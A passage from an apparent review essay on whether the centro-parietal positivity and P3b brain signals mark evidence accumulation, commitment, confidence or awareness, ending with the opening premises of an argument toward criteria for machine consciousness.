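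This refinement creates a problem for the accumulator account, however. A decision variable should last until the choice, and in these experiments the CPP does not. It would be the decision variable only for decisions that rest on one continuous piece of evidence, such as the fading ring or the sudden tone of an oddball task. In longer decisions, it would supply the steps that some other signal adds up. The process that generates the CPP would also need information about the person's current belief to calculate each step. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues suggest that the motor areas might send this information back, that other regions might supply a signal of surprise or uncertainty, or that expectations might already alter the sensory response. One of their candidates for the surprise signal is an arousal system that also changes pupil size. Noradrenaline affects pupil size, so Nieuwenhuis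 and colleagues' account might describe one input to the CPP even if it doesn't explain the whole component.

The motor system can hold the running total of evidence only if the person knows which movement goes with which answer. If evidence arrives in separate pieces and the person has no movement to prepare, something else must hold the total. *Cortex-wide Dynamics of Internal Decisions About Behavioral Context* studied a case in which people used the evidence to work out which rule to apply to an upcoming stimulus, rather than which button to press. According to one of its reviewers, the evolving belief could be read from a remarkably large part of the brain.

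It is unknown whether the CPP would keep the total in such a case. Experimenters could repeat the two-pulse task and reveal only at the end which hand stands for which direction. They could also remove the change of colour, which told people exactly when evidence was present and may have prompted them to stop accumulating during the gap. If the CPP then held its level between the pulses, its return to baseline in the original task would result from how people handled that task, not from a general property of the signal.

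## What the peak marks: a bound, a commitment or a degree of confidence

The CPP can fall back between two pulses of evidence while a person is still deciding, so its peak does not always mark the end of a decision. Researchers who call the P3b a decision signal may mean that it follows the accumulating evidence, or that it peaks when the evidence reaches a bound, when the person commits to an answer, or when they respond. In most experiments these events occur within a fraction of a second, and the recordings cannot distinguish the possibilities. Making people wait before they answer, or letting them correct themselves afterwards, separates the events in time.

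### Four events that usually coincide

Suppose a person watches two overlaid sets of stripes for 1.6 seconds and, once they have disappeared, has to say which set had the higher contrast. She starts accumulating evidence after 0.2 seconds, and the total reaches a bound at 0.5 seconds. She could still change her mind at that point, because the latest evidence is still on its way through her visual system. At 0.7 seconds she commits, and nothing she sees after that affects her answer. She presses the button at 1.9 seconds.

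In the drift-diffusion model, reaching the bound and committing are the same event, but in people they can be separate. Desender and colleagues describe how someone answering with a slow arm movement can start towards one answer and end at the other, because evidence that arrived after the bound was reached reversed the choice. People can also commit without reaching the bound. If the stimulus is hard to judge, the accumulated evidence may not reach the bound before the stimulus disappears, and the person has to commit to whichever answer is ahead.

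Each reading of the peak makes its own prediction:

| If the peak marks | It should come | Its height should |
|---|---|---|
| the evidence gathered so far | when the evidence ends or the person stops using it | be greater when she has gathered more |
| a bound | when the total reaches the bound | be the same on every trial that gets there |
| commitment | when later evidence stops affecting the answer | not depend on the evidence, so a guess should produce a peak too |
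| the response | at the time of the movement | be zero when nobody moves |

### When the answer has to wait

Twomey, Kelly and O'Connell (2016), in *Abstract and Effector-Selective Decision Signals Exhibit Qualitatively Distinct Dynamics*, had people watch noisy evidence for more than a second and report their decision only afterwards. The CPP peaked well before the evidence ended and then fell, while EEG signs of motor preparation stayed raised until the response, so the peak did not come from the movement.

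The usual interpretation is that people reach a bound early, stop gathering evidence and wait. Behavioural results give this some independent support. If a person used all the evidence, making a noisy stimulus four times as long would double the signal-to-noise ratio of her accumulated evidence, because the signal grows in proportion to time and the noise only with the square root of time. Kiani et al. (2008) varied the duration of the stimulus and found that accuracy improved distinctly less than it would have if the decider had used all the evidence.

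A 2026 experiment tested whether people also stop early when most decisions are hard. Sixteen people looked at two overlaid gratings (striped patterns), both at 50% contrast. After 1.2 seconds, one grating rose in contrast and the other fell by the same amount. Both disappeared 1.6 seconds later, and people then had half a second to press a button for the grating whose contrast had risen. On a fifth of trials, each grating changed by 40 percentage points, which made the choice very easy. On the others, each changed by only 10 points, for 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds, before the contrasts became equal again. Nobody told the participants that the duration varied, and the difference was too faint for them to be confident that it had gone.

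On the hard trials, accuracy rose with every increase in duration and reached about 75% at 1.6 seconds, so people were still using evidence from the second half of the stimulus. The CPP climbed slowly on these trials and stayed up until the gratings disappeared. On the easy trials it climbed more than twice as high, peaked about half a second after the contrast changed, and fell back to baseline while the gratings were still on the screen. The visual cortex's response to the contrast difference stayed steady, so visual adaptation does not explain the fall in the CPP.

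On easy trials the CPP peaked half a second in, more than a second before anyone pressed a button. Some process had evidently ended by then, but it is harder to show that the process was deliberation. The researchers compared models with and without a bound, and people's accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer a bound. They inferred one from the CPP by assuming that the CPP traces the decision, so the result is not independent evidence for that assumption. A more direct test would be to reverse the contrast on some easy trials just after the CPP peaks. If people's answers followed the new evidence, they had not yet committed when the signal peaked.

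The experiment also left open what kind of process ends at the peak. In the integration model, the CPP is a running total that falls once it reaches the bound. The rival model is a version of extrema detection, where a single extreme reading settles the choice. That reading sets off a brief wave of fixed shape, and the average of many such waves looks like a slow climb. If no reading is extreme enough, the person guesses. The two models fitted the choices and the CPP about equally well. The integration model's fit required the easy evidence to be 8.7 times as strong as the hard evidence, compared with 4.9 times for the rival model. The rival's ratio was closer to the physical difference in contrast, which was fourfold, and to the difference in how fast the motor signal climbed, which was only 3.5-fold. But the integration model came closer to the biases and the falling bound that the motor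 signals showed.

Both models include a bound, but they place the peak at different times relative to it. In the integration model, the wave peaks at the moment of crossing. In the rival model, the wave only begins at the crossing, so a wave 0.4 seconds long would peak 0.2 seconds later. This resembles older theories in which the P3b follows a completed judgement. The claim that the easy trials ended early therefore holds whether or not the climb is real, but the exact time they ended depends on which model is right.

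On the hard trials, the height of the CPP just before the gratings disappeared did not differ reliably between the four evidence durations (p = 0.3), while the motor signal was further towards the correct hand after longer evidence (p = 0.003). The CPP rises whichever answer is ahead, so random fluctuations raise its average even when there is hardly any evidence. For example, if noise takes the total to +3 on one trial and −3 on another, the average total is 0 but the average CPP is 3.

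### Urgency and a bound beyond the CPP

If the CPP rose to a fixed bound, it would reach the same height at every choice in tasks with an immediate response, but its height often varies. According to *Confidence is predicted by pre- and post-choice decision signal dynamics* (Grogan, Rys and colleagues, 2023), Steinemann et al. (2018) and Kelly et al. (2021) found that signals of motor preparation reach a consistent level just before the response, while the CPP is higher before correct answers and lower when the person has taken longer. Component overlap could also lower the CPP on slow trials, as Frömer and colleagues would point out, but it would not explain why time pressure changes the CPP's height even when reaction times are the same.

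An urgency signal would produce the whole pattern. Urgency is activity that grows with time regardless of the evidence and adds to the evidence in the motor system. Suppose a person responds when her motor preparation reaches 10 units. Strong evidence adds 12 units a second, weak evidence adds 4, and urgency adds 4. When she is in a hurry, urgency starts at 2 instead of 0.

| | Time to respond (seconds) | Evidence total at the response | Motor preparation at the response |
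|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, no hurry | 0.63 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Weak evidence, no hurry | 1.25 | 5 | 10 |
| Strong evidence, hurry | 0.50 | 6 | 10 |
| Weak evidence, hurry | 1.00 | 4 | 10 |

Motor preparation always ends at 10, but the amount of evidence needed to trigger the response falls as time passes, and falls further under time pressure. A modeller who looked only at the evidence would describe the same behaviour as a collapsing bound that, in this example, starts at 10 and drops by 4 units a second.

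If this account is right, the bound that ends the decision lies downstream of the CPP. The CPP supplies the evidence, urgency is added to it, and the person chooses when the sum reaches a threshold. The peak of the CPP would still show roughly when the decision ended, but its height would show only how much evidence the person had by then. The account also explains why, in the fading-ring experiment, the beta signal reached the same level before false alarms and correct detections while the CPP did not. Boubenec and colleagues' listeners had a lower peak when they had waited longer for the change, as expected if urgency grows over time.

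The motor signals provide direct evidence of urgency. Kelly et al. found that when people know evidence is about to appear, beta activity over both sides of the head starts to shift towards its threshold before there is any evidence to accumulate. In the 2026 contrast experiment, it shifted in the last 0.2 seconds before the contrast changed, even though people could not respond for another 1.6 seconds. On the hard trials, preparation already favoured the hand the person would eventually use, so the answer depended partly on the starting level of preparation.

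However, the bound cannot lie only in the motor system, because people who silently count targets have no movement to prepare and still produce a CPP. McCone et al. (2026) studied tasks with delayed responses and found that another slow brain potential, which grows while people wait for something they expect, also behaved like an urgency signal. They infer an urgency to finish deciding that does not depend on having to respond at once. Reaching the motor level does not trigger the movement either. On the easy trials of the contrast experiment, about 0.8 seconds after the contrast changed, motor preparation had reached roughly the level seen at the response, and it stayed close to that level until the signal to answer.

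### Evidence after the choice

If the peak marked commitment in the strict sense, the signal should stop accumulating evidence once the person has responded. In *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015) found that it continues. Twenty-eight people saw a series of colour words, each for 0.4 seconds. They had to press a button quickly if the word and its colour disagreed, such as "red" in blue letters, and hold back if the two matched or the word was the same as the one before. If they pressed by mistake, they had to press a second button as soon as they noticed.

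People pressed by mistake on about 43% of the trials where they should have held back, and they reported 68% of these errors. Before correct presses, the CPP rose to about the same height whether the answer was fast or slow. This comparison left out presses faster than 350 milliseconds, because early visual responses distorted the voltage on those trials. The CPP faded after a correct press but rose again after an error that the person went on to report. This second rise was steeper when the report came sooner, and it reached a fixed height just before the press that reported the error. The typical report came 560 milliseconds after the word had disappeared, so people were no longer getting evidence from the screen.

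Murphy and colleagues interpret the renewed rise as a decision about whether the press had been wrong. The rise was absent, on average, after correct presses and after errors that people failed to notice, so it was not a continuation of the original decision. Part of the evidence seems to have come from the medial frontal cortex, where slow rhythmic activity rose at about the time of the errors that people later reported. Noticed and unnoticed errors already differed about 120 milliseconds before the wrong press, so the brain was beginning to register the mistake before the press was complete.

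The error positivity is a wave that follows an error and usually peaks 200 to 600 milliseconds after the response. Desender and colleagues argue that it is the same signal as the CPP, accumulating evidence after the choice. The brain might go on weighing left against right, or switch to weighing "I was right" against "I was wrong". Their simulations show that the two schemes produce equally accurate confidence judgements and error reports, so researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone which one people use.

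Grogan and colleagues tested this by controlling what people saw after choosing. Twenty-five people judged which of two overlaid gratings had the higher contrast, answering as soon as they liked. One second later they gave a final answer on a six-point scale from "certain left" to "certain right", so they could change their minds. During that second the gratings either stayed on the screen or disappeared. When the gratings disappeared, the CPP returned gradually to baseline, regardless of how sure people were in their final answer. When the gratings stayed, the CPP fell more slowly, and it rose again on some trials where people were unsure. It ended highest when the final answer was "maybe", whether or not that answer reversed the first choice, and it was about equally low when people were certain their first choice was right and when they were certain it was wrong.

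This is hard to reconcile with a signal that accumulates only evidence of a mistake, because that signal should be largest when a person is certain of the mistake. Grogan and colleagues suggest that people keep sampling evidence after a choice and stop once they are sure enough of either answer. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Murphy's participants saw no further evidence after their choice and only ever reported errors, while Grogan's still had evidence in front of them and had to say which answer they now favoured. *Distinct neural markers of evidence accumulation index metacognitive processing* (2024) reports a pattern closer to Murphy's. In a motion task, a larger CPP after the decision was associated with a stronger wish to change one's mind, but only after errors.

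Some of the earlier evidence for a confidence signal after the choice is an artefact of measurement. Suppose the CPP is 8 microvolts at the press when a person is confident and 5 when she is not, and has fallen to 2 in both cases 300 milliseconds later. If researchers set the voltage at the press to zero, the later values become −6 and −3, and the unsure trials seem to have a CPP 3 microvolts larger. Grogan and colleagues found no such difference after the gratings had disappeared. When they subtracted the voltage just before the press, the difference appeared, reproducing an effect that Boldt and Yeung had reported in 2015. Some choices are still followed by a CPP, but after an ordinary choice with no further evidence there is little sign that its size varies with confidence.

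### Whether the height follows confidence

A third possibility is that the height of the CPP at the choice reflects how sure the person is. This cannot happen in the simplest accumulation model, because confidence at the choice never varies. In the coin example, someone who always stops at a lead of 8 is always 96% sure. If urgency makes her stop at a lead of 4 when the tosses have gone on too long, the odds that she is right are 1.5 to the fourth power, or about 5 to 1, and she is only 84% sure. Her confidence then depends on the lead at which she stops, so a signal that follows the accumulated evidence will also follow her confidence.

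In Grogan and colleagues' other experiment, 25 people judged the direction of moving dots and reported their answer and their confidence with a single key press. The CPP just before the press was higher when they were more confident, mainly because it was higher for "certain" than for "probably" or "maybe". When confidence rose by one standard deviation, the CPP rose by only 0.05 standard deviations, so confidence accounted for well under 1% of the variation between trials. Single-trial EEG is mostly noise, so the true relation could be stronger, but nobody could infer a person's confidence from one trial.

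Daniel Feuerriegel's group at Melbourne did not find this link at first. In 2022 they reported that confidence was associated with a wave further forward on the head, which had spread across the scalp and distorted the voltage at the parietal electrodes. Grogan and colleagues used a transformation that reduces such spread and still found the effect. *Neural correlates of confidence during decision formation in a perceptual judgment task* (Ko, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment by the Melbourne group. Twenty-eight people judged which of two flickering squares was brighter on average, then rated their confidence from "surely incorrect" to "surely correct". This time the CPP before the response was higher when people were surer of being right, and variation in the brightness gap between the squares did not explain this. The two groups now agree on the direction of the effect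 before the choice. Both also find that, when there is no new evidence, the link after the choice comes from the baseline. It is unknown why the 2022 experiment came out differently.

Ko and colleagues also made both squares brighter on some trials, which made people more confident but less accurate. Across the whole experiment, the CPP followed confidence, but its height before the response did not differ between correct answers and errors. *Camouflage patterning modulates neural signatures of attention and decision-making* (2024) similarly reports that certainty and reaction time predicted the height of the CPP but accuracy did not. These results suggest that the signal follows the evidence as the brain registered it, including any errors. A separate confidence signal is not needed to explain them, since brighter squares could increase the activity accumulated for both answers.

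*Similar EEG Activity Patterns During Experimentally-Induced Auditory Illusions and Veridical Perceptions* (2021) argues that the CPP reflects a confidence signal separate from the decision variable. People who reported snippets of speech that were not there had a lower CPP than those who heard real ones. The paper argues that a decision variable should reach the same level at every response, whereas confidence should be lower for a false alarm. This assumes a fixed bound. If the bound varies with time or expectation, which the paper also considers, the accumulated evidence can be lower for a false alarm too.

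The confidence results conflict with one version of the accumulation account. In a race between two groups of neurons, a voltage that sums both groups is higher after a hard decision. If confidence depends on how far ahead the winner is, as race models often propose, a higher voltage should go with less confidence, but researchers find the opposite. To fit the results, either the CPP would have to reflect something closer to the difference between the groups, or the winner would have to stop at a lower level in slow decisions, as urgency implies. The peak's height is therefore probably a rough measure of accumulated evidence, which usually goes with confidence.

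### Whether the peak marks commitment

Timing is the best argument for calling the P3b a sign of commitment. The CPP peaks close to the response when people answer immediately. When they must wait, it peaks long before the response on easy trials, when they have probably already decided. It also appears when people commit to not responding. In the colour-word task, the CPP was large and peaked late on trials where people correctly held back, as expected given how rare these trials were.

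But people also commit to answers without producing a peak. In the camouflage experiment, the CPP was evident when people were certain or fairly sure of their answer, but absent when they guessed. In detection tasks, according to Desender and colleagues, the signal rises less clearly when people correctly decide that no target was present. On the hard trials of the 2026 contrast experiment, people always gave an answer, but the average CPP stayed on a plateau. A matching colour or a repeated word is evidence for withholding a response, and the signal appears when there is evidence for an answer of either kind, but is weak when people reach an answer by default.

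The CPP can also peak before the person has settled on a choice. It rises and falls after a first pulse of evidence that leaves the choice open, and after some peaks people change their minds. One could still say that each rise ends in a provisional commitment, as Desender and colleagues do when they call the first crossing of the bound an initial commitment. But a commitment that later evidence can undo is much weaker than one that ends deliberation, and we cannot tell the two apart from the recordings at the moment of the peak.

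The safer claim is that a P3b to a task-relevant stimulus shows that the brain has evaluated evidence for some answer, and that the peak marks roughly when this evaluation stopped or paused. This holds whether the climb is a running total or an average of brief waves, and it allows for a bound in the motor system and a later change of mind. For the P3b to a sudden tone or letter, the claim also depends on the P3b and the CPP being the same signal.

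## Deciding and being aware: three ways they could be related

Even if a P3b shows that the brain evaluated evidence about a stimulus, we cannot conclude that the person was aware of it without knowing how deciding relates to being aware. The two are not simply the same, since people sometimes answer correctly about things they say they did not see, and they see many things without deciding anything about them. Researchers have proposed three possibilities: deciding and being aware are separate processes, awareness is itself a decision, or both draw on the same evidence but use it differently.

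### Three positions

According to the separate-process view, the P3b reflects the decision about a stimulus, and awareness comes from a different, probably earlier, process. Proponents usually point to the visual awareness negativity, a more negative voltage about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus when people see it than when they miss it. *New evidence and challenges in ERP and MEG correlates of consciousness* (Filimonov, Koivisto and Revonsuo, 2026) describes this wave and a late positivity, at about the time of the P3b, as the two most reliable ERP correlates of visual awareness from the past twenty years. It also notes that three earlier reviews judged the early wave to be a proper correlate. On this view, a person sees a letter at about 200 milliseconds, and the P3b follows because she has to decide whether the letter is the target.

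According to the threshold view, awareness is the outcome of a decision. The neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Roozbeh Kiani describe it as a "decision to engage". The brain evaluates many things unconsciously, and one becomes conscious when the evidence for engaging with it reaches a bound. A parent who wakes to a baby's cry but sleeps through louder traffic would be an example, because the sleeping brain must have evaluated both sounds. Dehaene similarly connects accumulation with workspace theory, proposing that evidence accumulates unconsciously until it reaches a threshold and triggers the broadcast that makes the content conscious.

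The threshold view does not specify when awareness begins during the P3b. If the wave reflects accumulating evidence, its rise is unconscious and awareness begins near its peak. If it reflects the broadcast, awareness begins near its start. For a wave that rises from 250 to 500 milliseconds after the stimulus, these onsets are about 250 milliseconds apart, so researchers who use the P3b to test for awareness have to choose between the two interpretations.

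Kang et al. (2017) studied when people become aware of having decided. According to *Decoding time from space*, a review of experiments that use a clock to time mental events, participants watched moving dots around a rotating clock hand. The dots disappeared after a random time, and a tone told participants to report the direction of motion. They then indicated where the hand had been when they became aware of their decision. The reported times were earlier for stronger motion and followed a drift-diffusion model. For four of the five participants, a model fitted only to these times also predicted how often they answered correctly. This is good evidence that people notice when their accumulation of evidence ends. But participants could see the dots all along, so it was the decision that entered awareness at the bound. The experiment does not show that seeing the dots also depends on a bound.

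The shared-evidence view, which Pereira, Perrin and Faivre have developed, relies on a leaky accumulator, whose total drains away at a rate proportional to its size:

dx = (v − λx) dt + s dW

This is the drift-diffusion equation with an added leak, λ. *Evidence accumulation explains the duration of perceptual experience and its associated confidence* proposes that an experience begins when the accumulated evidence crosses a perceptual bound, and that the same process explains how long the experience seems to last and how confident the person is.

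Suppose the bound is 4 units and the leak is 2 per second. A faint flash takes the total to 3, a moderate one to 6 and a strong one to 12. The person does not see the faint flash. After the other two, the total shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t), so it falls back to 4 after 0.20 seconds for the moderate flash and 0.55 seconds for the strong one. If the experience lasts as long as the total stays above the bound, the strong flash seems to last longer. If confidence depends on how far the highest total was from the bound, she is also more confident that she saw the strong flash. She is less sure when she says there was no faint flash, because the total came within 1 unit of the bound. If she is made to guess what the faint flash looked like, she can still use the 3 units she gathered.

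On both the threshold view and the shared-evidence view, awareness begins when the accumulated evidence reaches a bound. The views differ over what else can use the evidence. On the shared-evidence view, a choice can draw on a total that never reaches the bound for awareness, and the total can keep changing after it crosses that bound.

### When the signal follows what people report

*The EEG signature of sensory evidence accumulation during decision formation* (Tagliabue, Veniero and colleagues, 2019) separated the strength of a stimulus from how clearly people experienced it. Eleven people looked for a small patch, slightly lighter or darker than the grey background, that appeared for 30 milliseconds. The researchers used three contrasts, chosen so that each person could detect the patch about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. A quarter of the 800 trials had no patch. One second after the patch,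 people said whether it had been lighter or darker, guessing if necessary. Then they rated what they had seen on the four-point Perceptual Awareness Scale as no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience or a clear one.

When the researchers compared ratings using the same mixture of contrasts, the CPP was larger at every step up in clarity. When they compared contrasts using the same mixture of ratings, the CPP hardly changed, and none of the differences was significant. Even when people answered incorrectly, the CPP was larger for a "brief glimpse" than for "no experience", the only two ratings with enough of these trials to compare. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that people may base their ratings directly on the height the decision variable reaches, which fits the shared-evidence view.

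However, almost any signal that influenced the ratings would produce this result. Suppose the brain's response to a patch varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0.5 for a weak patch and 1.5 for a strong one, and a person reports a brief glimpse whenever the response is between 0.5 and 1.5. On trials with this rating, the average response is 0.96 for weak patches and 1.04 for strong ones. The difference between the averages shrinks from 1 to 0.08 because the ratings have already sorted the trials by response size.

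The experiment therefore shows that the CPP and the ratings have a common source, but the ratings could reflect confidence instead of experience. The researchers told people to rate clarity regardless of how sure they were of being right, but they acknowledge that clarity and confidence are probably correlated for such faint patches.

The trials without a patch are harder to fit with a direct link between the CPP and awareness. People rated 88% of them "no experience", yet the CPP still rose about as high as it did when a patch was shown and rated "no experience". Tagliabue and colleagues attribute this to people searching for evidence, and note that random fluctuations alone can raise the average CPP. If they are right, a small CPP shows only that someone was trying to decide. A test of awareness would then have to use the CPP's height, or whether it reached some level, rather than just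 its presence.

### What "seen" and "unseen" sort

Researchers usually look for signs of awareness by comparing trials on which people say they saw a stimulus with trials on which they say they did not. These answers depend on the person's criterion, which is how strong an impression has to be before they will say "seen". Signal detection theory distinguishes the criterion from sensitivity, which is how much the effects of a stimulus on the person differ from the effects of its absence.

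Suppose her internal response averages 0 when there is no stimulus and 1 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. With a lenient criterion she says "seen" when the response exceeds 0.5, and with a strict one when it exceeds 1.5:

| | Lenient criterion (0.5) | Strict criterion (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| "Seen" when there is a stimulus | 69% | 31% |
| "Seen" when there is none | 31% | 7% |
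| Average response to "seen" stimuli | 1.51 | 2.14 |
| Average response to "unseen" stimuli | −0.14 | 0.49 |

Her brain responds to the stimuli in the same way in both columns. With the strict criterion, though, "unseen" stimuli evoke a response well above the no-stimulus average of 0, which a researcher could take as evidence of unconscious processing. The response to "seen" stimuli also looks larger than with the lenient one. With the lenient criterion, the apparent unconscious processing disappears.

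Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues found this pattern in two EEG experiments in which they made people's criteria stricter or more lenient without changing accuracy. Strict criteria inflated the measures of both conscious and unconscious processing, and lenient criteria reduced both. The Perceptual Awareness Scale, which Tagliabue and colleagues used, did not prevent these shifts.

Sandberg and Overgaard, who helped to develop the scale, objected in a published comment that researchers already knew that awareness ratings depend on criteria. They also thought the manipulation too extreme. Participants received punishments, and the instructions told them to choose the lowest rating only if they were "100% convinced" that no square had appeared. In *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’* (2025), Fahrenfort and colleagues concede that people might have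 read this instruction as a request for confidence, and that their experiment was a caricature of normal practice. They reply that criteria also shift without punishment, for example when targets are more common in some blocks than in others. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the effect is as large in ordinary experiments, but the logic of the example holds for a criterion shift of any size.

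The criterion is also a problem for the threshold view. If the bound for awareness were the same as the criterion for saying "seen", rewarding people for saying "seen" more often would make them conscious of more things. Fahrenfort and colleagues cite experiments in which changing how often targets appeared shifted people's criteria but not their experience. The threshold view therefore requires one bound for the experience and another for the answer. The CPP in a detection task could reflect progress towards either bound.

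### Accumulation without a report

Pereira, Megevand and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring*, investigated whether accumulation depends on having to answer. They recorded single neurons in one person with epilepsy, who had an array of tiny electrodes in the left posterior parietal cortex, near the intraparietal sulcus. A device on the right wrist vibrated for a tenth of a second, so weakly that the participant felt it only about half the time. In the first experiment, the participant pressed a key on feeling a vibration. Of 186 neurons, 81 responded differently to felt and missed vibrations. In 14 of these, firing increased before the key press at a speed related to reaction time, as in the recordings from monkeys.

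In the second experiment, the participant answered aloud at least a second after the vibration and rated their confidence. Using the combined activity of 86 neurons, the researchers could tell felt vibrations from missed ones with a score of 0.88 when the participant was confident and 0.63 when the participant was unsure, where 0.5 is chance. The neurons' activity therefore still differed between felt and missed vibrations when no hand movement was involved.

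In the third, the participant had no task and let their mind wander while the device vibrated at strengths from zero to five times the threshold. Fourteen of 96 neurons fired more for stronger vibrations. Pereira and colleagues take this as evidence that accumulation contributes to awareness beyond the act of reporting. The inference is weaker than it looks because nobody asked the participant which vibrations they felt, and a neuron can respond to the strength of a vibration without accumulating evidence.

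The researchers then fitted a leaky accumulation model to EEG and behaviour from 18 volunteers doing a similar task. In the model, a person feels a vibration if the accumulated total reaches a bound at any moment, and confidence depends on the distance between the highest total and the bound. The model reproduced people's confidence well when they felt a vibration, missed one or correctly reported none (correlations of about 0.8), but less well for false alarms (0.33). Because the researchers fitted the accumulator to the EEG difference between felt and missed vibrations, its match with the EEG is not independent evidence that the EEG signal accumulates.

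Two findings favour the shared-evidence view over the view that accumulation ends at a bound. The patient's neurons went on firing faster for a short time after the key press. The model that based confidence on the highest total of accumulated evidence also fitted better than one that based it on the total at a fixed delay after the bound. Pereira and colleagues still suggest that crossing the bound could trigger ignition, as on the threshold view. They add that testing this would require recordings from more of the brain, and that accumulation may be necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

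Stockart, Msheik and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical evidence accumulation for visual perception occurs irrespective of reports*, ran three preregistered experiments on vision in 29 people with electrodes inside their brains. When people responded immediately, fast electrical activity in the visual cortex, the inferior frontal cortex and the anterior insula rose at a rate that correlated with reaction time. In the ventral visual cortex, which helps people recognise objects, this activity differed between seen and unseen stimuli when people answered after a delay, and between strong and weak stimuli when they only watched. It also varied with people's confidence in the stimuli they detected.

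The passive experiment shows that this activity does not require a report. It does not show that the activity tracks awareness, because the stimuli also differed. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* that comparing strong and weak stimuli in a passive design means little on its own, but is informative alongside a task in which people report on stimuli of constant strength. The delayed task is such a task, so together the two experiments make a fairly good case that the ventral visual cortex accumulates evidence that contributes to seeing. The paper also notes that a no-report task removes only the outward report, since people can still silently judge what they see.

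These results support a link between accumulation and awareness, but the accumulator in the ventral visual cortex is probably not the source of the parietal P3b. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* provides a closer match in time, using recordings from ten patients. Targets reported as seen evoked a larger positive voltage on the scalp between 350 and 500 milliseconds, and some sites inside the brain showed a gradual build-up between 230 and 490 milliseconds. But the difference on the scalp was at frontal sites. The patients also had to report what they saw, so the study cannot separate awareness from the decision to report it.

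### Accumulators without consciousness

If the brain accumulates evidence in many places at once, reaching a bound may not be enough to make something conscious. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (Yang, 2026), a theoretical paper, proposes that the information must also change format. Much of the brain works with continuous quantities, such as the speed of a ball or the brightness of a patch, but reasoning and language need discrete symbols that stay the same whatever the size or source of the input. Yang identifies conscious access with the translation of a range of continuous states into one symbol, together with a projection back from the symbol to those states. For example, the sight of a poodle, the sound of barking and the feel of fur can all lead to the symbol for "dog".

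Accumulators are on the continuous side of this division. When someone decides where to look, one brain circuit gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and the eyes move, and a different circuit does the same for decisions about where to reach. Many such processes can run in parallel without any of them becoming conscious, whereas the symbolic system handles roughly one thing at a time. In Yang's account, the broadcast central to workspace theory is a consequence of successful translation, and broadcasting an untranslated state would not make it conscious.

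If the proposal is right, brain activity should shift from graded similarities to sharper categories when people report a stimulus, and this shift should be weaker or absent when they fail to report the same stimulus. Yang also expects the P3b to shrink for highly practised categories, such as written words in one's native language, even though people are conscious of them. But practised judgements are usually also faster and easier, which can itself change the P3b, so a smaller wave alone would not show that Yang is right.

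One difficulty is that a threshold already turns a continuous quantity into a discrete outcome, such as an eye movement to the left or right. To exclude such cases, Yang requires a symbol to be independent of any one sense or scale and to combine with other symbols. The CPP then fits neither format neatly, because it is graded like a continuous quantity but resembles a symbol in not depending on a particular sense or movement. The clarity ratings are less of a problem, because Yang holds that a consciously accessed state exists in both formats at once. The continuous part could therefore make one glimpse clearer than another while the symbol stays the same.

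### A correct guess, an irrelevant picture and an unnoticed interruption

A person might say she did not see a patch, yet guess better than chance whether it was lighter or darker than the background. She has decided on an answer, so a threshold theorist can't say that every decision makes its content conscious. The theorist would have to say that awareness requires deciding that something is there, which she did not do. On the shared-evidence view, her guess uses accumulated evidence that stayed below the bound for awareness. On the separate-process view, sensory information could guide her answer without the process that produces awareness.

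How often she guesses correctly on "unseen" patches also depends on her criterion for saying "seen". Suppose light patches shift her internal response to +1 on average and dark ones to −1, with a standard deviation of 1, and she guesses from the sign of the response. If she says "seen" only when the response is more than 1.5 from zero, she will be right on about 78% of "unseen" patches. If she says "seen" whenever it is more than 0.5 from zero, she will be right on about 62%. Some of what looks like unconscious knowledge may therefore be weak experience that she was unwilling to report. In Tagliabue and colleagues' experiment, the CPP on correct trials was smallest when people reported no experience. But random guesses between two answers are right half the time, so the correct trials without reported experience mix lucky guesses with informed ones.

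People also see things they have no reason to act on. In *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, people played a video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. On a third of trials, the game paused half a second after a picture appeared, and players said whether they had seen one. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish seen from unseen pictures on these trials and used it to label the rest. The visual awareness negativity appeared whether or not there was a question. The P3b appeared only on trials with a question, 800 to 1,000 milliseconds after the picture and so 300 to 500 milliseconds after the question. Naccache et al. (2016) argued that the P3b is still a plausible correlate of conscious access. A workspace theorist can reply to such findings that a player who expects no question may register the picture only fleetingly, without making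 it available for reasoning and report. This reply is hard to refute, because asking the player about the picture makes it relevant. But if access required this much engagement, we would be conscious of much less than we normally suppose.

If people do see the irrelevant pictures, the separate-process view explains the missing P3b most easily. The other two views could still be right if the accumulation that matters for seeing happens elsewhere, for example in the ventral visual cortex. Scalp EEG can miss activity from small groups of neurons, so a missing P3b does not mean that nothing accumulated. Whichever view is right, the P3b could not be used to tell whether someone is aware of a stimulus they have no reason to judge.

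In the interrupted fade, the CPP's trajectory changed although people apparently did not notice the interruption. If the CPP reflected what people were aware of at each moment, they should have noticed something. A bound for awareness would explain why they didn't, because the interruption usually came before the accumulated evidence reached the bound, while that evidence was still unconscious. The separate-process view is also consistent with this result, since a change too slight to see could still slow the accumulation.

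The evidence that people missed the interruption comes only from questions in pilot sessions. Someone may notice a slight change but forget it or not think it worth mentioning, especially if asked only at the end. Experimenters could instead stop the task at random moments and ask whether the latest fade had been interrupted, including uninterrupted fades for comparison. If people answered no better than chance but the build-up of their CPP still changed on the interrupted fades, the signal would be tracking evidence that they could not report.

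## From the brain signal to a criterion for machines: the argument step by step

A machine has no scalp and produces no P3b, so a finding about the P3b can bear on machine consciousness only by way of a theory. The reasoning that connects them has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes, and ignition starts the broadcast.
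2. The P3b is a sign that ignition has happened.
3. The P3b is larger when people report a stimulus than when they miss the same stimulus. Given premise 2, this finding supports premise 1.
4. A content is conscious because of the processing it takes part in, whatever material does the processing.
5. Criteria for consciousness in machines should therefore describe the processing in premise 1.

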